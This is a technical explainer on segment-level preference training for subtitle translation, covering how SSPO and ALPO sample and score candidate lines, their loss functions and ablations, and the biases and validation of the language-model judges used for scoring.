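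### How ALPO mixes the prefix

Like SSPO, ALPO samples candidates for each line after the chosen earlier lines, but it uses a different prefix for training. For each earlier line, the training prefix includes the chosen translation with probability λ and otherwise a random translation from that line's stored candidates. Cui and colleagues raise λ from 0.2 to 0.6 during training. Both members of a pair still follow the same prefix, so the comparison remains fair in the earlier sense.

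The last line of a file follows 34 translated lines. About 7 of these are deliberately chosen at the start of training, and about 20 at the end. A random draw can also land on the chosen line, which raises these numbers slightly. The random lines come from the frozen SFT model, so they stand in for the trained model's imperfect output but don't change as it does. They also may not be very typical, because the sampler removes duplicates. If it draws evenly from what is left, a wording that the model produced ten times is no more likely to be drawn than one it produced once.

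The model can also train on a pair after a different beginning from the one the sampler used. By line 6, the two beginnings are almost never identical at the start of training, and they match only about a tenth of the time at the end. In the fox example, ALPO could draw the henhouse line after "He's a sly old fox", choose it over the plain line, and then train on that preference after "He has a lot of experience", where a viewer would prefer the plain line. The stored scores don't show this conflict because the judge scored the lines without the earlier translations.

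Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed as a remedy for exposure bias, has a similar flaw. At each word, the method randomly chooses whether the model continues from the correct word or from one of its own, but the next word it must predict always comes from the original text. Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this can teach the model the wrong thing even with unlimited data.

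Suppose a language contains only two texts, "salt, pepper" and "cup, saucer", and they are equally common. If the program always replaces the first word with one the model generated, "pepper" follows "salt" half the time and "saucer" follows it the other half, so the model learns to ignore the first word. If the program replaces the first word half the time, the model learns to follow "salt" with "pepper" 75% of the time instead of the correct 100%.

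With ALPO, the model may learn to prefer lines that are good regardless of the earlier translations, and so become less consistent from line to line. This risk is limited because the source lines are always in the prompt, training keeps the model close to the reference model, and many pairs of candidates would rank in the same order after either beginning. The risk is greater for running metaphors and forms of address.

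### Does mixing help?

Cui and colleagues tested the mixing by comparing mixed prefixes directly with shared prefixes made up only of chosen lines. Three language models scored the translations from 0 to 100, and the table gives their average scores.

| | English to Chinese: accuracy | Naturalness | Vividness | Chinese to Thai: accuracy | Naturalness | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 86.5 | 82.1 | 59.2 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 66.0 |
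| ALPO without mixing | 89.5 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 88.8 | 83.7 | 71.6 |
| ALPO | 90.6 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 91.9 | 84.7 | 74.1 |

Without mixing, vividness falls by 3.2 points in Chinese, about a fifth of ALPO's total improvement over the SFT model, and by 2.5 points in Thai, nearly a third. The shared chosen prefix alone produces the rest of the improvement. Accuracy in Thai falls by 3.1 points, more than when Cui and colleagues removed any other single component. Naturalness is slightly higher with mixing, so there is no sign that mixing makes the lines fit together less well. The evaluation prompts contain several consecutive lines, so the evaluators had some chance to notice a clash.

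The differences are well above the scoring noise. The same two systems appear in the paper's main results, where their scores differ from these by at most 0.2 points. But the ablation gives only one result for each version, and two training runs with the same settings could differ by more than 0.2 points.

It's also unclear whether mixing helps by reducing exposure bias. Random changes to the prefix might help by themselves, for example by keeping the model from relying too heavily on the exact wording of earlier lines. Bengio and colleagues tested this in image captioning by replacing some correct words with random ones. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, ordinary training scored 89.5, random words 90.9, and the model's own words 92.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came without showing the model any of its own mistakes. The ALPO paper has no such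 control. One possible control would be to insert candidates that the trained model is unlikely to write and see whether the benefit remains.

### Two schedules in opposite directions

Classic scheduled sampling starts with correct beginnings and moves gradually towards the model's own, whereas ALPO starts mostly with random candidates and moves towards the chosen lines. This seems backwards for a method meant to reduce exposure bias, since the model is conditioned on fewer imperfect beginnings as training goes on.

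The models' starting points explain much of the difference. Bengio and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and an untrained model writes nonsense. When they used only the model's own words from the start of training, the CIDEr score fell to 49.7, and in a second task, writing out the grammatical structure of sentences, many of the results weren't valid structures. ALPO begins with a competent translator. Its random candidates are roughly what that translator would write, and as training makes the chosen lines more likely, a higher λ keeps the prefixes close to the model's current output. On this reading, both schedules are meant to end with the beginnings that the finished model will produce.

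Cui and colleagues don't compare 0.2 and 0.6 with a constant or decreasing λ, so their ablation supports mixing in general but provides little evidence about whether this schedule is a good one.

A simple change would remove the mismatch between sampling and training. The sampler could occasionally put a random candidate into the prefix while building the pairs, and training could then use the same prefix for each pair. This would need no extra candidates, and a judge that also saw the earlier translations could take them into account. But the prefixes would be fixed before training, so they wouldn't change as the model improves. Keeping them current would require sampling again with the updated model, as Xie, Goyal and colleagues did with tree search. Each round would repeat the slowest stage of the process.

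## The loss: one comparison for each segment

Once the sampler has stored a chosen and a rejected version of each line, SSPO applies the DPO loss to every line separately and adds up the results. For line i, let pᵢ be the shared prefix, and let Δᵢ measure how far training has shifted the odds between the two versions:

$$\Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid p_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid p_i)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid p_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid p_i)}$$

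Δᵢ is zero at the start of training. A value of 0.3 means that the odds of the chosen version against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35. The two losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\right)\right]$$

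SSPO's loss differs from the whole-response loss in three ways. SSPO gives each line its own sigmoid and adds up the terms outside the sigmoids, while the whole-response loss adds up all 35 lines inside a single sigmoid. SSPO's sum also skips the lines that failed the gate. Finally, in the whole-response loss, each version of a line follows the earlier lines of its own response.

### How a single sigmoid saturates

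The slope of −log σ(z) has size σ(−z), which scales every update a comparison makes to the model. This gradient factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to tell the two versions apart. The next table shows it for a 35-line file in which every line has moved by the same amount, with β = 0.5.

| Δ of every line | Growth in odds | Factor for each segment | Factor for the whole response |
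|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.11-fold | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 0.38 | 0.00000003 |

At Δ = 0.3, the input to the single sigmoid is 0.5 × 35 × 0.3 = 5.25, and its factor is about 0.005. The input to each line's own sigmoid is only 0.15, and its factor is about 0.46, nearly 90 times as large. The whole-response loss has almost stopped training the model even though the model's preference on each line has hardly changed.

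The single factor also applies equally to every line. Suppose one easy line has reached Δ = 10 and the other 34 are still at zero. In the whole-response loss, the factor is 0.007 for every line, including the 34 on which the model has learned nothing. In the SSPO loss, it is 0.007 for the easy line and 0.5 for the rest.

The ALPO paper (Cui et al.) makes a related argument about what it calls gradient dilution. If two responses differ in quality on only a few lines, the gradients from the other lines outweigh the useful ones.

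Saturation is a likely reason why whole-response training does poorly on subtitles, but neither subtitle paper measured it. One could test it by repeating the whole-response control with a smaller β. At β = 0.5/35, or about 0.014, the whole-response factor in the example would also be 0.46. The effect of saturation may be milder than the table suggests, because both methods use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. Saturation also can't be the only reason, since the ALPO paper's control with separate prefixes improved vividness considerably despite using a single sigmoid.

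### Moving the sum in existing pairs

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) changes the position of the sum but still uses ordinary whole-response pairs. Its method, ADPO, cuts both responses into the same number of roughly equal parts and compares the first part of one with the first part of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Each comparison has its own sigmoid, and each part is conditioned on the text before it in its own response. With only one part, ADPO is the same as DPO.

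The table gives the accuracy of four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Number of parts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 64.4 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 88.0 | 68.6 |
| 128 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 |
| 256 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 70.0 |

Splitting the responses into two parts made little difference, but splitting them into 128 or more helped all four models. With 256 parts, the average gain over DPO was about two points, while repeated training runs typically varied by about 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 40.3% with DPO to 45.8% with 128 parts. So the position of the sum in the loss matters even when the sampling stays the same. Training took at most 5.7% longer.

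It is less clear that saturation explains the gain. A larger β makes a sigmoid flatten after a smaller change in the odds, so if saturation were the cause, DPO should fall further behind ADPO as β rises. Oi and colleagues tried β = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. ADPO's lead on GSM8K grew with β for Gemma (from 1.1 to 1.7 points) and Qwen (0.2 to 2.0), but shrank for DeepSeek-Math (3.1 to 1.6) and Llama (6.1 to 1.0).

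ADPO also can't correct the labels. A person or program judges which of two complete responses is better, and the loss treats that one judgement as 256, as if the better response were better at every point.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, replaced the single judgement with a score for every sentence. They took existing pairs of responses to general instructions and had GPT-4o score each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted average turns the five scores into one weight r per sentence. The method then selects the N highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the N lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one, where N is the number of sentences in the shorter response, and pairs them up:

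$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\, r_k^+ \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_k^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_k^+)} - \beta\, r_k^- \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_k^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_k^-)}\right)\right]$$

Here u⁺ and u⁻ are the paired sentences, and each probability is conditional on the text before that sentence in its own response. The selection drops weak sentences from the chosen response when it is longer than the rejected one, and keeps all its sentences when it is shorter. The paired sentences needn't be about the same thing, so an explanation from one response might be paired with a greeting from the other.

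The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, 2D-DPO raised the win rate from 29.4% to 30.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 25.9% to 27.0% for Llama3-8B, with error margins of about ±2 points. A version that used only the helpfulness score scored between DPO and 2D-DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose by 2.4 points for Qwen2-7B but only 0.4 for Llama3-8B.

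| Method | Source of the two versions | Same beginning? | Basis for preferring one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response DPO | complete responses | no | one judgement of the whole |
| ADPO | complete responses | no | the same judgement, reused for every part |
| 2D-DPO | complete responses | no | a score for each sentence |
| SSPO and ALPO | new candidates for each line | yes | a score for each line |

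A segment-level reward model, which is trained to rate each part of a response instead of the whole, can supply the scores in place of GPT-4o. Li and colleagues trained three reward models on their data and compared them on one example, so the comparison is only an illustration. The model trained on whole-response scores could not tell the good sentences from the bad ones. The model trained on one score per sentence could, but only the model trained on all five aspects detected that the second sentence was redundant.

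When one response in a stored pair contains a bad sentence, the other usually has no better sentence that follows the same beginning. Better scores alone don't supply one, so the loss can make the bad sentence less likely but can't train the model on a better alternative. SSPO and ALPO do extra sampling to get that alternative.

### How much each line counts in ALPO

SSPO gives every line that passes the gate the same weight and the same β. ALPO varies both:

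$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i\,\log\sigma(\beta_i\,\Delta_i)\right]$$

$$\delta_i = \frac{|\mathcal{T}_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\mathcal{T}_j|} \qquad\qquad \beta_i = \frac{r_i^+ - r_i^-}{\max_j\,(r_j^+ - r_j^-)}$$

- gᵢ is the gate, which is 1 if the line takes part in training and 0 if it doesn't.
- δᵢ is the diversity weight. |𝒯ᵢ| is the number of distinct candidates for line i, so δᵢ is the line's share of all the distinct candidates in the file.
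- βᵢ depends on the score gap, the chosen version's score r⁺ minus the rejected version's score r⁻. The line with the largest gap in the file gets a β of 1.

Cui and colleagues reason that a line with many possible translations should count for more because it has more room for vivid wording. The next table shows the calculation for an invented file of four lines. Its last column, gᵢδᵢβᵢ/2, is the size of the initial push on the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities.

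| Line | Distinct candidates | Score gap | Gate | δ | β | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning." | 2 | none | 0 | 0.07 | none | 0 |
| "We should leave." | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "You've done it now." | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| "He'd sell his own mother." | 12 | 25 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The last line gets ten times the push of the second, mostly because its β is five times as large. Its diversity weight is only twice as large. That weight can differ by at most a factor of four between two lines that pass the gate, because such lines have between 4 and 16 candidates.

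A larger β gives a stronger push at first, but the push fades sooner. For σ to reach 0.9, the odds must grow 9-fold with a β of 1, 39-fold with 0.6, and about 59,000-fold with 0.2. Ignoring the diversity weight, a line with a β of 0.2 gets a stronger push than one with a β of 1 once the odds on both have grown about 12-fold. ALPO trains for only 75 steps at a low learning rate, so most lines may never reach that point.

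βᵢ is relative to the largest gap in the same file, so it doesn't measure how clear a preference is in absolute terms. A gap of 6 points gets a βᵢ of 1 in a file with no larger gap, but only 0.15 in a file where another line has a gap of 40.

### Which of the additions matter

Cui and colleagues removed these components in turn and measured the vividness of English-to-Chinese translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

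| Version | Vividness | Change from full ALPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full ALPO | 76.6 | |
| Fixed β of 0.5 | 74.7 | −1.9 |
| Without the diversity weight | 72.4 | −4.2 |
| Without the gate | 70.2 | −6.4 |
| Without either weight | 67.4 | −9.2 |
| SFT model | 59.2 | −17.4 |

The gate and the diversity weight together account for more than half of ALPO's improvement over the SFT model. The gate has a larger effect than any other single component, including prefix mixing. The ranking is the same for Chinese to Thai, where the drops range from 2.0 points with a fixed β to 3.8 points without either weight.

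Without the gate, ALPO would have to train on lines with only one or two distinct candidates, which have no third-lowest score. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the rejected version for these lines, and a poor substitute rule could have made the gate look more valuable in the table than it is.

The test with a fixed β also doesn't isolate the benefit of giving clearer pairs a larger β. When a line has only four candidates, ALPO's selection rule can mark the lower-scoring version as chosen. The line-specific β happens to reverse such a pair, but a fixed β does not, so some of the 1.9 points may come from these accidental corrections.

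### Other losses in place of DPO

The framework doesn't depend on DPO. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues kept ALPO's sampling and weights but replaced the DPO term with two alternatives. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected versions, and it has no reference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses all the candidates instead of two. It gives each candidate an *advantage*, its score minus the average score of the group, divided by the standard deviation:

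$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much each candidate can contribute, and a penalty keeps the model close to the reference. For the line about history repeating itself, the five candidates scored 92, 88, 85, 82 and 70, with a mean of 83.4, so their advantages are about 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.8. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to lowering the likelihood of the worst candidate, which ALPO's pair selection deliberately leaves out.

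| Vividness | English to German | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 64.4 | 59.2 | 54.9 |
| ALPO with DPO | 74.8 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| ALPO with SimPO | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| ALPO with GRPO | 74.3 | 77.1 | 81.3 |

The three losses are within three points of each other in every direction, and all beat the SFT model by at least nine points. SimPO scores about two points lower on accuracy in two of the three directions. GRPO is slightly better than DPO on all three qualities from English to Chinese and slightly worse on all three in the other directions. Removing the gate or the diversity weight lowered the scores more than any change of loss, so which lines the model trains on seems to matter more than the formula for comparing their versions.

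### Keeping the output format

A subtitle translator must return every line in a fixed layout so that a program can match it to its source. The SSPO loss doesn't cover this layout because its terms contain only the probabilities of the translated lines. The repeated source lines and the brackets around the translations are part of the prefix. But the same parameters produce all the text, so an update that improves the timing of one line can also disturb the layout.

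The DPO loss does little to prevent malformed output, because Δᵢ depends only on the difference between the two versions. If training makes both versions less likely by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, but the lost probability goes to other text, which may be malformed. The segment-wise loss probably increases this risk. With β = 0.5, the whole-response sigmoid reaches 0.9 when Δ totals 4.4 over all the lines. In the segment-wise loss, each line has its own sigmoid, which reaches 0.9 only when that line's Δᵢ is 4.4.

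Cui and colleagues observed the problem when they updated all the model's parameters with the SSPO loss. The models sometimes left out lines, departed from the layout or produced completely broken output. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's Chinese-to-English results, where the SFT model's average duration penalty was 0.423.

| Training | Lines in the correct format | Duration penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 81.2% | 0.258 |
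| All parameters with a token-level KL penalty | 96.9% | 0.283 |
| LoRA | 99.8% | 0.272 |

The first remedy adds a term to the loss. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical. At each position t in the output, the *token-level KL penalty* compares the trained model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the reference model:

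$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SSPO}} + c \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\big)$$

In SSPO, the weight c is 0.0001. The penalty also applies where the next token should be a bracket or the start of a source line, so the loss increases if the model departs from the layout.

The second remedy is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which limits the changes that training can make. LoRA freezes the original parameters and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices:

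$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With r = 16, as in SSPO, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 160,000 numbers. Cui and colleagues apply LoRA to three kinds of matrices in the model's attention layers and set α to 32. They recommend LoRA over the KL penalty because it keeps the format better and needs less memory, although it requires more training steps than updating all the parameters.

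The difference between 96.9% and 99.8% matters in practice. In a file of 35 lines, full training leaves an average of 6.6 lines in the wrong format, the KL penalty leaves about one, and LoRA leaves about one line in every 14 files. The errors probably cluster, since a collapsed output spoils many lines at once. LoRA's timing is only slightly worse than full training's, by 0.014 on the duration penalty.

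The required format also limits how strongly SSPO can train the model. A smaller β improved the timing but sometimes damaged the layout, and more data improved the timing until the share of correctly formatted lines fell sharply. Cui and colleagues chose a β of 0.5 and about 10,000 lines as a compromise.

### What a local loss leaves out

The main theoretical objection to a purely local loss is that it ignores how a line affects the lines after it, a drawback already noted for shared prefixes. A derivation by Li and colleagues also shows that an optimal model would account for this effect.

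Suppose a pun scores 90 but makes the next line awkward, which will probably score 60 as a result. A plainer version scores 84 and leads to a next line that scores 82. The loss trains the model to prefer the pun because it scores 6 points higher in the local comparison, even though the plainer version scores 16 points higher over the two lines together.

The omission is harmless if the rest of the file would turn out equally well after either version. It also doesn't change which version wins if the chosen version's lead is larger than the harm it does later. In the example, the lead is 6 points and the later harm is 22, so the omission does change which version wins.

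Timing mostly meets this condition. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, PPO, a reinforcement learning method that counts later lines, also timed lines less well than SSPO. An exception is a sentence that runs across two lines. A translator can shorten the first line by moving a phrase into the second, which then becomes too long. The local loss counts only the improvement in the first line.

The condition fails almost completely in mathematics, but the tree-search methods avoid the problem because they score each step by how well its continuations turn out. Their loss still compares two versions of one step, so the short-sightedness comes from the score rather than from the separate sigmoid for each segment.

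Subtitle translators could use the same remedy, but continuing each of a file's 700 candidates to the end of the file five times would add 59,500 translated lines. Stopping each continuation after two lines would add only about 6,700 and might be enough to catch a split sentence or a pun that spoils the next line.

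## Scoring segments with a metric or a judge model

SSPO scores a line by timing synthetic speech, while ALPO asks a language model how vivid the line is.

### Timing a line

For SSPO, Cui and colleagues use edge-tts, Microsoft's online speech service, though any speech synthesizer would do. A program measures the duration of the audio, so a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates or their order.

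The main weakness of this measurement is that a synthetic voice may not match an actor's timing, since Cui and colleagues note that emotion changes how long a line takes to speak. If an actor spoke the source line about history in 2.65 seconds, instead of the synthetic voice's 2.89, the 2.66-second candidate would fit better than the one SSPO chose. Subtitle files record when each line starts and ends, so a developer could use that time slot instead, although a slot may include a pause.

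SSPO filters candidates for quality with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two models with about 10 billion parameters each that rate a translation without comparing it to a human one. The filter removes only the worst fifth of the candidates, so small rating errors matter only near the cut-off. The two models would be less suitable for choosing vivid lines, as the four sentences that appear in both subtitle papers illustrate.

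| Candidate | Duration penalty | Quality rating | Vividness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "History repeats, but we can't go back to what was." | 0.23 | 85.6 | 70 |
| "History might replay, but mankind cannot go back in time." | 0.16 | 84.2 | 85 |
| "Although history may repeat itself, humans cannot return to the past." | 0.15 | 91.4 | 82 |
| "History often echoes, yet … turn back the clock." | 0.35 | 89.8 | 92 |

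The quality models give their highest rating to the third sentence, an almost word-for-word translation. The vividness judge puts it third.

### What ALPO's judge reads

ALPO's judge is Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model with 14 billion parameters. For each subtitle line, Cui and colleagues give it a single prompt with these parts:

- an instruction to give every translation of the line a whole-number vividness score from 0 to 100
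- three criteria with weights: accuracy (30%), natural spoken language that suits the scene (30%) and expressive power (40%)
- descriptions of translations that deserve 100, 50 and 0
- one worked example
- the source line, the source lines around it, and all the candidates, labelled with letters

The judge returns only the scores. The weights are guidance, and no program combines separate marks. If the judge did follow the weights exactly, a candidate could lose 20 points on accuracy, gain 20 on expressive power and score two points higher overall, and a reader could not tell this from the single score.

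In the final evaluation, Cui and colleagues separated accuracy from vividness and told the evaluator to ignore accuracy when judging vividness. The same separation would be useful during sampling. A developer could first discard inaccurate candidates, as SSPO does, and then rank the rest by vividness.

The prompt's worked example is the line about history, and it gives the first and last sentences in the table the same scores as the table does, 70 and 92. The published scores therefore illustrate the prompt's standard but are not evidence of how the judge scores an unfamiliar line.

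### Scoring candidates together or separately

Scoring all the candidates in one prompt takes one call per line instead of about 15, and it lets the judge compare them. Judges that see one response at a time tend to give similar scores to everything. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. On a ten-point scale, good responses usually scored above 8, but some judges gave the worse ones an average between 7 and 8. When judges rated the same response repeatedly, at least one in five ratings differed from the most frequent score. *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (2025) describes the same problem in building preference pairs for models that answer questions about images, where separate scoring left many candidates tied.

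*Judged in Company* (2026) finds that when a judge scores items together, its verdict on one depends on the others in the prompt. The paper covers three tasks (grading students' answers, rating harmful comments and guessing star ratings from reviews). For ALPO, this matters less within a line, where only the order of the candidates counts, than between lines. The loss gives more weight to lines with larger score gaps, but each line is scored in a separate prompt, so a line gets extra weight if the judge happens to spread its scores widely there.

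*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a language model's own probabilities to locate the first wrong reasoning step in a solution. Suppose the model gives three successive steps a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of being correct, each assuming the earlier steps are correct. The chance that the first error is in step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, compared with 22% for no error at all. Earlier work found joint judgements more reliable, so the method can also score several solutions in one prompt, but the researchers found that it could fail when the solutions influenced one another.

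A compromise is to score a few candidates at a time. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) scores responses in overlapping groups of three, then scores each group again in reverse order, so every response gets six scores. For ALPO's 15 candidates, this would take 30 short prompts per line.

### How Cui and colleagues validated the judge

Cui and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with human raters in four directions: English to Chinese, English to German, Chinese to English and Chinese to Thai. In each direction, they took 500 subtitle lines with ten translations per line. One was the professional subtitle, one came from Google Translate, one from the SFT model, and seven from large language models such as GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

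Four people rated the translations between Chinese and English, and two rated those in each of the other directions. All the raters were native Chinese speakers studying translation at university. Qwen3-14B and three larger judge models scored the same translations four times in shuffled orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

They then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Qwen3-14B's correlation with the human raters was at least 0.82 in every direction. With ten translations, 0.82 means the two rankings typically place the same translation a little under two positions apart. That is good agreement for a model that needs little enough compute to score millions of lines.

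But the study tested an easier task than the one ALPO requires. The ten translations came from very different systems. In the later English-to-Chinese evaluation, Google Translate averaged 54 points for vividness, the SFT model 59 and GPT-5 71. Telling such systems apart raises a judge's correlation. During sampling, the judge must rank up to 15 attempts by the same SFT model, and these attempts differ much less.

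A rough calculation shows how much this could matter if the human ranking is correct, quality and judging errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors stay the same size while the real differences between candidates shrink. The last column applies ALPO's rule of pairing one of the top three candidates with the third-lowest.

| Real spread among candidates | Judge's correlation with true quality | Pairs in the right order |
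|---|---|---|
| as in the validation study | 0.82 | about 97% |
| half as large | 0.58 | about 86% |
| a third as large | 0.43 | about 77% |

The actual spread is unknown. To find out, the same raters could rank the SFT model's own candidates for a few hundred lines.

Qwen3-14B also agreed closely with the three larger judges, but agreement between language models is weaker evidence. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used a judge model to play a student choosing between two tutors' answers. Two of the researchers also chose between the answers in 204 pairs. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with one of them on 74.0% and the other on 73.0%. A second judge model agreed with the first on 81.4%, apparently because the two models share some habits that the people don't.

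The same work also shows why a good average can be misleading. The judge's estimate of a student's general preferences was very consistent when the answers swapped places, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be perfect). Reliability fell to between 0.82 and 0.87 for how those preferences shifted from question to question. Each segment pair depends on a single judgement, whereas a comparison of two translation systems uses averages over thousands of lines.

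However, the two researchers chose the judge's top choice 85% of the time when it was most confident, compared with 62% when it was nearly undecided. This supports giving more weight to larger score gaps, as ALPO does, provided that those gaps reflect confidence in the same way.

### Order

The judge in the tutoring study favoured the answer presented first, enough to raise a 50% chance of being chosen to about 56% to 62%. Puech and colleagues collected judgements in both orders and found that the two sets correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72. Averaging the two sets removes a constant order bias, but not disagreements specific to particular pairs.

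The problem can be worse when the texts are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles at matched lengths and four judges compare the summaries. When a judge had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the result in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality. One model's fifteen translations of a short line could easily be that close in quality.

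The strength of the bias also depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is not clearly different from chance, so a correction developed for one judge may not suit another.

The order of the scoring instructions can also affect a judge model's scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) gave six judge models a list of possible scores with descriptions and changed only the order of the list. This changed the top-rated response on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifted the results. Cui and colleagues shuffled only the translations in ALPO's validation study, so the study doesn't show whether the fixed order of the criteria affects the scores.

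Cui and colleagues advise users of ALPO to shuffle the candidates, score them several times and average the results, but their published sampling algorithm lists only one scoring step per line. A few repetitions may be enough. Among the judges that improved in Xu and colleagues' tests, three orders of the score list gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

A check that takes less compute would be to score all the candidates once, then ask the judge to compare only the chosen and rejected lines, in both orders. The sampler could leave a line out of training if the verdict flips. Zarei and colleagues' results suggest also letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before it decides. Together, these two changes reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65%.

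### Length and family resemblance

Before Zarei and colleagues matched the lengths of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only about 14 words longer on average. With matched lengths, the figure fell to 57%. The tutoring judge slightly favored shorter answers, so length bias doesn't always favor longer text.

In the table of history lines, the sentence that scores 70 for vividness is the shortest when spoken, and the one that scores 92 is the longest. The judge may be biased toward length, but vivid phrases often do need more words. A developer can compare the average length of the chosen and rejected lines before training. If the chosen lines are consistently longer, the model will probably learn to write longer subtitles, whether or not the judge was right about their vividness.

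Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Xu and colleagues cite research that attributes this to predictability, since a model assigns higher probability to its own wording and that of closely related models. In ALPO, the judge is Qwen3-14B and the main translator is Qwen2.5-14B. A general preference for Qwen's style has little effect when every candidate comes from the same translator, because it raises all the scores together. It could matter when the sampler adds a professional translation, which might then score too low.

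A judge's preference for predictable wording could also affect how it chooses between candidates from one model. It would favour the more conventional translations, which is the opposite of what ALPO is for. The evidence for this bias is mixed. One of Zarei and colleagues' models served as both summariser and judge, and it didn't favour its own summaries more than the other judges did.

### What a single line leaves out

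The source lines around a subtitle help the judge recognise a wrong pronoun or an unsuitable tone, and later lines can show that the subtitle sets up a joke. But the judge can't detect repetition, because the prompt leaves out the earlier translations. If three characters agree to join a robbery, "Count me in" could deserve the best score each time, but using it for all three would make the scene sound monotonous.

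Scoring lines separately also ignores how a text develops. A character may speak plainly for most of a film so that one outburst has more force. A judge that rewards vividness in every line encourages the translator to make the plain lines colourful too, so the outburst stands out less.

The judge can't see the picture or hear the actors either. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, language models translated "nature" with the Chinese word for the natural world, though in this scene it meant a person's character. A judge that reads only text could make the same mistake.

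These gaps are smaller in subtitling than in free writing, because the source text fixes the content and order of the lines. When a model writes a long report section by section, the later sections don't exist yet when the judge scores an early one, so the judge can't check whether that section leaves out a definition that a later argument depends on, or uses an example that would have worked better elsewhere.

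### Why the judge is a separate model

ALPO could have avoided running a second model by having the SFT model score its own candidates, but a model that misinterprets a line when translating it will probably make the same mistake when scoring. One of Cui and colleagues' examples is a Chinese idiom for a person of extraordinary ability, literally "three heads and six arms", which GPT-4o translated word for word. As a judge, GPT-4o might well mark down the trained ALPO model's version, "She must be a superwoman", as inaccurate.

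Self-scoring could also reinforce existing habits. The SFT model tends to translate literally, so if it gives higher scores to wording it assigns high probability, it will choose literal lines, and training will make them more likely. Fine-tuning the model to return numbered translations may also have left it unable to follow a long scoring prompt reliably.

If the model being trained also serves as the judge, its scores could rise because it has become more lenient, even if the translations have not improved. Using a frozen copy as the judge keeps the standard fixed but preserves the model's original misunderstandings. ALPO samples and scores all its candidates before preference training begins, so the standard would shift only if a developer repeated the whole process with the updated model as judge.

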